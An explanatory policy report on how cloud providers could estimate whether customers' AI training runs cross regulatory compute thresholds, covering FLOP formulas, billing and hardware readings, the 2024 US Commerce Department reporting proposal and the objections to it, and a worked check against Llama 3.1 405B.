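# How cloud providers could detect customer training runs that cross compute thresholds

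## What a compute threshold counts and what a cloud provider can see

Developers of large AI models often train them on hardware rented from cloud providers. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models whose training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. A regulator can ask the developer whether a model has crossed such a threshold, but the cloud provider is another possible source. The provider knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, and it has readings from the hardware, but it normally never sees the model. How much it can infer about the size of a training run depends on what the thresholds count and what its records contain.

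### Operations, chips and rented clusters

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training sets these parameters. Software repeatedly passes text through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, using trillions of words or word fragments (tokens). A training run is all of this computation. Most of it usually happens in pre-training, on a huge general dataset, followed by shorter stages such as fine-tuning on more specialised data. Laws differ on which stages count towards a threshold. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A single answer takes almost no computing compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that a model with hundreds of millions of users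 can eventually use far more computing for inference than it did for training.

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP measures how much computing a run used, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works. Thresholds for models apply to the total, so a slow cluster will also cross one if it runs for long enough.

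Training runs this large need accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Each server, or node, holds several accelerators, and a fast network joins the nodes into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on the same model at once. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They report that leading training runs usually last two to four months.

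Buying such a cluster takes a great deal of money up front, so many developers rent. The relevant arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and networking and chooses what software to run on them. Because the customer chooses the software, the provider generally does not know which model is running, unlike a company that sells access to a ready-made chatbot. Some large developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to one provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that in these cases the developer and the provider both gain from fast progress and have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

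Lawmakers count operations because training compute is a rough sign of what a model can do. Across many models, prediction error has fallen as compute increased, along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Ability on practical tasks has also risen with compute, though much less smoothly. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, an outsider can check it without reading proprietary code, and a high threshold exempts anyone without a very large budget. But compute is becoming a less reliable sign of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so models trained at a fixed threshold become steadily more capable. Work after pre-training can also add more ability than its share of the operations would suggest. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer,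 devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to that stage, and the model's reasoning improved disproportionately. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release. Both works would use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, not to measure how dangerous they are.

### Counting from the model's side

The most direct count starts from the model itself. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is

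training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass therefore takes roughly two operations per parameter in many kinds of layer, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes two multiply-and-add steps per parameter, or four operations. One step passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other calculates how the parameter should change. Epoch AI likewise finds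 that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass in most layers. If the developer freezes a parameter so that it no longer changes, the chip can skip calculating its change, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for it instead of six. Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so training it takes about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Erben and colleagues put its pre-training compute at roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times 10^25 and well short of 10^26. By the formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

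The formula counts only matrix multiplication, but the other operations make up a very small fraction of the compute. Mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error, because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active experts. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for any given token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate the run's compute twentyfold.

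A developer knows N and D, but a provider usually knows neither, so it has to start with the chips and how fast each one can run. The standard reference is the H100, an accelerator that NVIDIA announced in 2022. NVIDIA has since released newer accelerators, such as the B200, but Heim and colleagues and Erben and colleagues both use the H100 as their example. The H100's peak rate is about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

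NVIDIA's product page lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 SXM. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that speeds up the arithmetic when half the parameters in each small block are zero, so using it for a dense training run overstates the peak by a factor of two. The chip's technical description by NVIDIA (2022) lists the two rates separately, with preliminary values of 1,000 trillion for dense arithmetic and 2,000 trillion for sparse. The peak also depends on the version of the chip and the number format. The H100 NVL is about 16% slower than the SXM at 16 bits, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak. One H100 SXM running at its dense 16-bit peak for a day would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 117,000 chip-days at that rate, and more in practice because real training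 runs achieve only part of the peak.

### What the provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider may hold into five layers: customer identity, billing records, cluster readings, chip readings, and the customer's code and data. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024. These sources are decent evidence of ordinary practice at the time, but they are not an audit. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates and meters its machines.

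Customer identity covers names, billing addresses, card or bank details, tax identifiers, and the internet addresses and devices from which people log in. Providers already collect this information, but it is the layer that customers can most easily falsify, and a well-funded customer can hide its real owner behind a shell company. For the few customers who rent at this scale, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the stricter know-your-customer checks that banks run on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately controls the firm. Providers need identity data to link an account, and any operations counted on it, to a legal person, but the data reveals nothing about the computation itself.

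Billing records are much more reliable. They show the hardware configuration the customer requested and how long it kept the machines, metered by anything from the second to the month depending on the contract. Every provider has these records because it needs them to send invoices, and Heim and colleagues judge them highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and they know the layout of their own networks. The layout helps rule out some jobs, because two nodes without a connection between them cannot share a job that needs one. But the customer pays the same for a reserved chip whether it trains a model, answers chatbot queries or sits idle, so the bill gives the provider only an upper limit on what the customer could have computed.

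Cluster-level readings, which include power draw and the traffic between nodes, come closer to measuring actual use. Providers collect them to keep the equipment healthy. A working chip draws far more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so a provider would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of device. Customers can distort these readings by changing how their software runs, but doing so would probably reduce performance. On a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the loss could be large enough to deter many of them. Heim and colleagues did not test this economic argument, and the deterrent weakens as the reward for hiding a run grows.

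Accelerators can report how busy their cores are and how quickly data moves through their memory. Hardware counters can also tally the operations a chip has executed, even by number format, which is the closest a provider could get to measuring compute directly. Providers collect chip data less consistently. Some gather utilization figures with existing tools, but Heim and colleagues say that recording the detailed counters for an individual customer is unusual and that a provider would have to state the practice explicitly in its terms of service. Access to chip readings also depends heavily on how the server is rented. On a virtualised server, the provider can run a hypervisor, a layer of its own software beneath the customer's system, and take readings from there. On a "bare metal" server, the customer is responsible for all the software, so chip readings are difficult to obtain and the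 provider controls only the network around the machine. As with cluster readings, a customer can disguise the pattern by accepting some loss of efficiency.

The code and data would show whether a run crosses the threshold, since they contain the parameter count and the number of training tokens, the two quantities in the formula. Providers do not normally collect this information. They build their services so that they cannot routinely inspect what a customer runs, and their terms allow access only with permission, for maintenance, or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues regard routine access as unacceptable. They see some promise in confidential computing, which uses hardware features that could let a customer prove a particular fact about a job without exposing the rest. In 2024, however, nobody had fully validated these techniques for this purpose in commercial use.

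A provider's strongest technical evidence is therefore of how much capacity it rented out, though this is also its least specific evidence. Evidence of how the customer used that capacity is easier to distort, and on bare metal servers some of it may not exist.

### One model, one account

Even complete and accurate hardware readings would not be enough to show whether a model has crossed a compute threshold, because providers record usage by account, not by model.

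One account may run many jobs. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute budget" for the total computation that a rented cluster can perform while the customer has it. A customer with a budget of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could train one model at three times the EU threshold, train six models at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each under the threshold, or use the whole budget to serve a chatbot to the public. The invoice could be identical in all three cases. Even an account used only for training may include abandoned experiments, which Erben and colleagues would leave out of the final model's total.

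A developer may also train one model through many accounts. It could train with one provider up to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, save the parameters, and then do the same amount of training with each of two other providers. The total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, but each provider would have recorded only a third of it. Heim and colleagues liken deliberate splitting to "structuring" in finance, where criminals break a large payment into small ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit. An innocent developer could produce the same records by switching providers partway through for a better price. If all the accounts are with one provider, its staff can compare the records fairly easily, but if they are spread across three, no single company has all the records.

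## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers report foreign training runs

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trains a large AI model on their machines. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls. Much of the argument over it concerned how much a cloud provider can know about a customer's work.

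### Two executive orders

The proposal carried out two executive orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move on before investigators can trace them. It directed the Commerce Department to make infrastructure providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. In a letter to Congress, the White House (2021) described the order as a further step in dealing with a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015.

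President Biden signed the second order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It dealt with AI in general and set a threshold of 10^26 operations. One part directed the Department to make the same providers report foreign training runs. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) tied the order to the same cyber emergency.

The proposal's legal authority came from the emergency. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This helps explain why an American developer could have trained the same model on the same chips without any report, and why the Bureau defined reportable models by their possible use in cyberattacks.

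The Department had done more to prepare the identity-check half of the proposal than the training-report half. It consulted the public on identity checks in 2021 and received 21 comments, two years before Order 14110 introduced the idea of training reports. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud providers, considered the training-report half too undeveloped to regulate yet. BSA (2024), which represents software companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, pointed out that the order behind the identity checks concerns the misuse of rented servers, while Order 14110 mostly concerns legitimate customers. Both groups asked the Department to split the proposal in two.

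### Which companies the rule would have covered

The duty applied to any American person or company offering infrastructure as a service, including resellers. It covered an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure included every US telecommunications reseller, whether or not it sold cloud services.

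The proposal's definition of a cloud service included both virtualised and bare metal servers, so a provider would have had to file the same report even where it could hardly monitor the chips.

Many customers rent from a foreign reseller, a company abroad that rents capacity from an American provider and resells it, so the provider may know only the reseller. Under the proposal, a provider could deal with foreign resellers only if they verified their own customers and passed on reports of training runs. A reseller had 15 days to report to the provider, which had to forward the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller ignored these duties and did not correct the problem, the provider had to suspend its service.

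Each provider would also need a written "customer identification program", the Bureau's name for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The provider would collect a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. If the customer or an owner was foreign, the provider would have to verify their identity and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last active.

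A provider that ran an approved programme to detect and prevent abuse of its services could be exempted from the identification requirements, but not from reporting training runs.

The Bureau's proposal would have required providers to describe, in a certification renewed each year, the procedures and tools they used to detect training runs. It did not prescribe a detection method or a minimum level of accuracy. A provider with the exemption would not have had to file the description, but it would still have had to report the runs.

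### What counted as a reportable transaction

The proposal required providers to file the report within 15 days of a "covered transaction" or of learning that one had occurred. It defined a covered transaction as any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. A transaction that was not initially covered could become so if a change of plan meant it might produce such a model.

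The Bureau did not propose a specific compute threshold. Its draft definition covered models that could aid activities such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation, and that met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or had other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model was one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Whether a model met the definition would ultimately depend on a list of technical conditions that the Secretary of Commerce would publish separately and update as the technology changed. The Bureau suggested that one condition might be pre-training compute above a specified amount.

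Order 14110 contained an interim test for the period before the Secretary acted. A model qualified if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At its peak rate, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Building one would take about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit rate, or about 25,000 at their 8-bit sparse rate, which is four times higher. The order did not specify which number format to use.

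A model had to meet both conditions, so a developer could have passed 10^26 operations on a slower cluster without the model qualifying. A cluster of 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, falls short of 10^20 operations per second even at the 8-bit sparse rate. At its dense 16-bit peak, it would still reach 10^26 operations in about 71 days. The cluster condition was easier for providers to check, though, because they know the size of the clusters they rent out.

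The Bureau defined training just as broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. SIIA asked it to exclude fine-tuning. A foreign customer might download a finished model that already meets the technical conditions and fine-tune it on a few dozen chips. Without that exclusion, the proposal, read literally, would count this as training a covered model, but the job would look like many other small jobs in the provider's billing records.

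### When a provider "knows"

A provider had to report a covered transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. The Bureau took its definition of knowledge from its export-control regulations. The definition covers certainty or near certainty that something is the case or will happen, as well as "awareness of a high probability" of it. A regulator can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning facts. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide to the proposal, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, calls this wilful blindness. NYU's corporate law blog, Compliance & Enforcement, calls the "high probability" test an equal alternative to actual knowledge. A provider therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that the customer had never explicitly told it about the transaction.

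The definition does not quantify "high probability". In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), the Bureau proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. Twenty years later it still used the old wording, which presumably requires more than a slightly better than even chance. Its commentary on penalties, however, used a looser standard, under which a provider would commit a violation by failing to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. An honest provider that missed an obvious sign would then also be liable.

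The definition also does not settle when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something, as Export Law Blog notes in discussing an export case against Amplifier Research. At a cloud provider, a salesperson may have heard about the customer's plans, an engineer may have noticed weeks of steady power draw, and the billing department has the chip count. Each fact alone might suggest little, but together they might amount to a high probability.

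In the second of the Bureau's four worked examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The American company has reason to believe that the foreign company intends to use the credits to train a covered model. The investment counts as a transaction with a foreign company because the proposal included any transfer of value. The proposal's definition of knowledge included "reason to believe", so the American company must report even if the foreign company has not yet started using any computing power.

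Without that reason to believe, the example would not settle the matter. The other three examples don't settle it either. In the first, the customer proposes a model whose specifications meet the technical conditions. In the third and fourth, the American company trains the model on the foreign customer's behalf. The Bureau gave no example of the most common arrangement in this business, in which a customer rents chips without explaining what they are for.

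Suppose a foreign company rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days. The cluster's peak capacity over that period is about 7.7 × 10^26 operations, so the provider can be certain that the rental *could* result in a run above 10^26. If knowing of that possibility is enough, the provider has knowledge on the day it signs the contract. This reading fits the words "could result", and SIIA feared it. The Bureau's first two examples suggest a narrower reading, in which the provider must have some evidence of what the customer plans to train. Capacity alone would then not be enough to establish knowledge, because the customer could be using it for something else.

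Even on the narrower reading, a provider that noticed a rental of this size, saw the chips run at full capacity for weeks and deliberately never asked why would risk a finding of wilful avoidance. A general policy of not inspecting customers' data is a better defence, because the provider applies it to everyone for reasons of privacy and security. The Bureau asked the public which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign person is training a covered model. It could have removed much of the doubt by making a rental above a stated size one of them.

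### The information in the report

The initial report had to include facts about the customer and the training run. The Bureau estimated that writing one would take 20 minutes on average, which is plausible only if the provider already has the information. The table compares the required items with what a provider normally holds, based on the records Heim and colleagues describe and on industry comments.

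| Required in the initial report | What the provider normally has |
|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details of the customer and its owners | Much of it, though a customer can falsify it |
| Internet addresses and times of access to the account | Yes |
| Estimated number of operations in the run | An upper limit, from chips and hours |
| Expected start and completion dates | The dates of the rental |
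| Type of accelerator | Yes |
| Other training practices | No |
| Security policies for the trained parameters | No |
| Any theft of parameters or source code in the past four years | No |

A violation of the proposed rule could bring a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

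### Objections to the reporting duty

Trade associations focused on the lower half of that table. SIIA wrote that a provider normally sees only how much compute capacity and what type of infrastructure a customer is using. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations called the rule impractical because providers lack ready access to information on training or cybersecurity practices. BSA added that contracts and some local laws restrict what a provider may look at. The associations had an interest in a lighter rule, but their account agrees with the interviews and privacy policies that Heim and colleagues studied.

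SIIA also concedes much of what a report would need. An estimate based on billing starts from the capacity and type of infrastructure, and the proposal asked only for an estimated number of operations. SIIA's objection is therefore strong against the questions on training practices and security, but much weaker against a report limited to the customer's identity, the chips, the dates and the maximum number of operations. BSA made a similar suggestion, that the duty should apply only when a foreign customer had access to a very large, defined amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations. It acknowledged that this test would catch too much, because providers cannot tell what customers use large capacity for, and would also miss small but powerful models.

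A defined threshold would also answer another of SIIA's complaints, that almost any purchase of compute "could result, at some point" in a large model. SIIA was right that the phrase had no clear limit without a threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 1.2 million H100-days at peak, or 32 years for a customer with 100 H100s. If the rule included such a number, a provider could rule out nearly all of its customers by arithmetic. The exceptions would be customers who split a run between accounts or fine-tune an existing model.

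In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned that malicious actors could stay just below any threshold. They could, but they would have to use less compute for any single model. ITIF also doubted the comparison with banks, which must report suspicious payments to the government, because banks see the content of transactions and cloud providers generally do not. That is a sound reason not to expect providers to judge customers' intentions, but counting chips and hours does not require that judgement.

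The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include hosting companies and data centres, objected to how the Secretary would set the technical conditions. The Bureau planned to publish them as "interpretive rules", which US agencies can generally issue without consulting the public. The Coalition argued that conditions with binding legal effect require a consultation. The Bureau's own description of the Secretary's determination as binding supported this argument, although a full consultation for every update would have been slow at a time when AI was changing quickly.

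### The Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection was that reporting customers' training runs to the government could violate the Stored Communications Act. The Act prohibits companies that store or process data for the public from disclosing customer records to the government unless an exception applies. According to BSA, the government needs a subpoena for basic details such as a name, address or means of payment, a court order for other records about the customer, and a warrant for the content of communications. The proposed report asked for nearly all of the basic details. It also asked for facts about the training run, which BSA said would require a court order or a warrant, depending on how much they revealed. SIIA added that neither an executive order nor an agency's rule can override a statute.

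The Department had at least two possible answers. First, the emergency powers act behind the proposal allows the president to demand reports on the transactions it covers, so a court might have had to decide whether that act or the Stored Communications Act prevailed. Second, the Stored Communications Act permits disclosure with consent, and a provider could make consent a condition of very large rentals. BSA listed consent among the exceptions but did not think any of them fitted the proposal. Customers might also argue that consent the government has in effect required is not real consent. The proposal did not address the conflict between the two laws, and no court has had to resolve it for this rule.

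To address this problem, BSA proposed that foreign customers report their own compute use to the government, with the provider only checking that they had done so. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition similarly wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' certifications about their models. Relying on customers in this way would avoid most of the disclosure, but a provider would still need its own estimate of compute use to know which customers should have reported.

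The Act restricts what a provider may disclose, so it would not prevent a provider from estimating a customer's operations for its own purposes. SIIA also objected to collecting data, arguing that logging foreign customers' internet addresses would amount to using a "pen register", a device that records whom a person communicates with, and that doing so without a court order is illegal. This argument is less persuasive because providers already record the addresses from which customers log in.

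### Identity checks, cost and competition

Other critics doubted that identity checks would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that the checks in Order 13984 were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure. That conclusion may not apply to large training runs. Hackers use stolen identities and need a server only briefly, but a developer that wants tens of thousands of chips for months has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars, which gives the provider time and reason to investigate. A well-funded developer could still hide behind a shell company.

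The disputes over cost also matter less for customers training at this scale. The Bureau put the total cost of the proposal at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, while SIIA suggested that identity checks alone could cost $2.5 billion a year. SIIA assumed that cloud providers would spend the same share of revenue on the checks as banks do, about 5.2%. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, against the Bureau's estimate of $39. Spending $4,500 to review a small web-hosting customer would be unreasonable, but it would be a negligible expense for a provider when the customer is renting a cluster large enough to reach 10^26 operations.

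SIIA and ITIF both predicted that foreign customers would leave for providers outside the United States, partly from fear of American surveillance. ITIF also expected a new privacy dispute with the European Union, whose highest court had already struck down one arrangement for sending personal data across the Atlantic. Neither group estimated how many customers would leave. A rule limited to the largest rentals would give most customers no reason to leave, but the customers it affected would be among the most valuable.

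CCIA and its co-signatories suggested limiting the reports to customers from "countries of concern", which would exempt customers in allied countries. But a developer from a country of concern could rent computing power through a company in an allied one. To detect this, the provider would have to trace the company's real owners, and the same associations had argued that malicious actors would not give providers genuine identifying information.

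Some comments asked the Bureau to require less, but the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) supports the proposal's aims and criticises its enforcement as too weak. The Bureau planned to examine providers' written procedures but had few ways to check whether providers followed them. The Center wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of real cases every year. This would expose a provider that ignored its own procedures, but it would help less with one that followed them and had no reliable way to recognise a training run. The Center also wanted reports on foreign purchases of cloud resources likely to help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

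### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In a later notice on the cyber emergency, the White House (2025) recorded the revocation but still listed Order 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency. The revocation therefore removed the order that had called for the training reports but left in place the one that called for the identity checks. The Bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule for either. FR Tracker's entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no matching final rule, although an automated tracker can miss one.

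In September 2024, also under Order 14110, the Bureau separately proposed requiring developers to report on their own large models. A developer can do this from its own records of parameters and training data, but under the January proposal a cloud provider would have had to report on a run inside someone else's account.

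## Estimating the size of a run from rented chips and hours

A cloud provider can estimate how many operations a customer used from the chips the customer rented and the length of the rental, even if it cannot see the customer's model. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. An earlier proposal relies on the same kind of estimate. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government require providers to check the identity of any customer whose compute passes a set number of operations. Egan and Heim chose operations as the measure because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at the customer's code or data.

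The calculation is

operations = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that the customer's work achieves, averaged over the whole period. It is well below 100% in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips or for someone to replace a broken server. If a customer rents several types of chip, the provider does the calculation for each type and adds up the results. Erben and colleagues call this method the hardware-based approach, as distinct from the parameter-based formula, 6 × N × D.

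Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 34% of their peak speed. Each chip performs about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, and 30 days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 8.7 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider can take the chips and hours from its invoices and the peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications, but it has to assume or measure the utilization.

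### Billing records and hardware readings

Heim and colleagues call an estimate that uses an assumed utilization "theoretical". The provider adds up the peak rates of the chips in each node, then multiplies the sum by the time the customer had the node and by the assumed utilization. Heim and colleagues consider this estimate useful mainly as an upper limit, but it is strictly an upper limit only if the provider assumes 100% utilization, because chips cannot exceed their peak rates. If the provider assumes 34%, the result is a guess at what the customer probably did, and an efficient customer could exceed it.

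How close the upper limit is to actual use depends on the contract. A customer that rents nodes on demand pays by the second or the hour, so it has a reason to return them when the work stops. A customer that reserves a cluster for months has no such reason, so its bill may include far more idle time.

An "empirical" estimate replaces the assumed utilization with measurements. The most direct measurements come from the chips' hardware counters, though the provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. A simpler method is to record how busy the chips' cores are and multiply that by the time in use and the peak rate. The standard "GPU utilization" figure in NVIDIA's monitoring software is unsuitable for this because it measures the share of time during which the chip was running any program. A chip can show 100% utilization while performing only a third of the operations it is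 capable of, so a provider that used this figure would get an estimate close to the upper limit it had already calculated from the bill.

Memory traffic gives a less direct estimate. A provider can multiply the number of bytes a chip reads and writes by the number of operations the job performs per byte, if it knows both. But the number of operations per byte varies widely. Training performs many operations on each number the chip loads, whereas a chatbot generating text one token at a time rereads the model's parameters at every step and does comparatively little arithmetic on them.

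Power draw is even harder to convert into operations. Moving data also uses energy, so a chip that mostly moves data may draw a lot of power while performing few operations. Traffic between nodes indicates which nodes were working on the same job, though it does not measure arithmetic. Traffic in and out of the cluster can also suggest whether machines elsewhere took part.

The provider can combine these readings to get a fairly precise total for the account. But Heim and colleagues point out that even a measured total is only an upper limit for any single training run, because the provider cannot know that every operation contributed to that run. Chip counters also include some work that the parameter-based formula leaves out. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward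 pass adds two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the count from six to eight, or by a third.

### How many chips reach a threshold

An H100 has a peak dense 16-bit rate of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 34% utilization it performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A customer would need about 3,800 H100s to reach 10^25 operations in that time, and about 38,000 to reach 10^26. The table shows how these numbers change with utilization.

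| Utilization | H100s needed for 10^25 in 90 days | H100s needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 50% | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| 34% | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 20% | 6,500 | 65,000 |

Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure of around 60,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilization. At the rate used here, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, or 57% more than necessary.

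They do not show their working, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. A shorter run fits best, since reaching 10^26 operations in 60 days at 34% utilization would take about 57,000 H100s, which rounds to 60,000. They may have changed the duration in the text without updating the result, but that is a guess. A different version of the chip does not explain the difference. Their figure implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, and even the slower H100 NVL would raise the answer only from 38,000 to about 45,000. Using the 8-bit or the sparse peak would lower the answer. A utilization of 22% would produce 60,000, but they state 34%.

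The error matters if a provider uses the number to decide which customers to examine. A provider with a cut-off of 60,000 H100s would overlook a customer with 45,000, who could pass 10^26 operations in about 76 days at the same utilization.

### Testing the method on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published how many chip-hours and operations it used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so estimates can be checked against that run. The model dates from 2024 and is far from the current frontier, but developers have since become more secretive about such figures.

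Meta's documentation for the model lists 30.84 million H100-hours. Dividing by the 16,384 chips Meta used gives 1,882 hours per chip, or about 78 days, which is a normal length for a large training run. Meta's technical paper reports pre-training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the result of the parameter-based formula.

A provider that had rented Meta these chips would have known only the hours billed. At the dense 16-bit peak, 30.84 million H100-hours give an upper limit of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the run used little more than a third of that. If the provider had reported every customer whose upper limit passed the 10^26 threshold, it would have reported this run, which fell well short of it.

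Dividing the actual operations by the upper limit gives an average utilization of about 35%. Meta reported between 38% and 43% while the training software was running. The 35% average is probably lower because it covers all the hours, including those when the chips were not training productively. In one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, although it trained for more than 90% of that time.

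A provider that assumed 34% would have estimated 3.7 × 10^25 operations, within 2% of the correct figure, but only because Meta happened to achieve almost exactly 34%. Assuming 20% would have given an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25, and assuming 50% would have given 5.5 × 10^25.

All three estimates fall between the two thresholds, however, so the provider could have drawn the right conclusion without knowing the utilization precisely. It can check this by dividing each threshold by the upper limit, which gives the average utilization needed to reach that threshold. The run would have stayed below 10^25 operations only if utilization averaged under 9%, which would be very wasteful on such an expensive cluster. Reaching 10^26 would have required at least 91%, more than twice what Meta measured. A provider can do this division for any large rental, and the result is most useful when the required utilization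 is implausibly low or high.

This test was easier than a real case would be, because the published hours are for one known model that Meta trained mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. A provider would not know from a bill whether the hours went to a single model or which number format the customer used.

### How the unknowns change the estimate

The estimate is proportional to utilization. If large training runs achieve between 20% and 50% utilization, a provider that knows nothing else about the customer's efficiency will have a highest estimate 2.5 times its lowest. Measurements from the chips can remove most of this uncertainty if the provider can take them.

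A training run can perform more operations than a provider expects if it uses lower-precision arithmetic. An H100's peak rate doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so a provider that assumes 16-bit could set its upper limit at half the correct value. In 8-bit, the hours Meta used for Llama would allow 2.2 × 10^26 operations, and a run would need to achieve only 46% of peak to reach 10^26. The difference may be larger on newer chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the online forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit rate of NVIDIA's Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit rate. The bill doesn't show which format the customer uses, so a provider that has no other way to tell must calculate its upper limit from the fastest format that is practical for training.

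Idle time can only make an estimate based on the bill too high. If a customer reserves a cluster for 90 days and spends the first 20 installing software and testing the network, the bill covers 29% more time than the customer spent computing. Chip counters and power readings would reveal the idle time.

Failed runs are harder to remove from the total. When a server breaks during training, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the parameters and repeats the work done since then. Sometimes a run goes wrong mathematically, and the developer abandons days of it. The counters include the lost operations because the chips performed them, even though none of the results survive in the finished model.

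Experiments can account for more compute than the final run. Before a developer commits to a large run, it trains many smaller models to compare designs and datasets. Egan and Heim estimate that total compute use could be two to four times what the final run takes, but they offer this in a footnote without data, so it is only a rough guide. If that ratio had held for the Llama run and Meta had rented all its capacity from one provider, Meta would have been billed for 62 to 123 million H100-hours. The upper limit at 16-bit precision would have been 2.2 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 operations, or about 6 to 12 times the size of the run.

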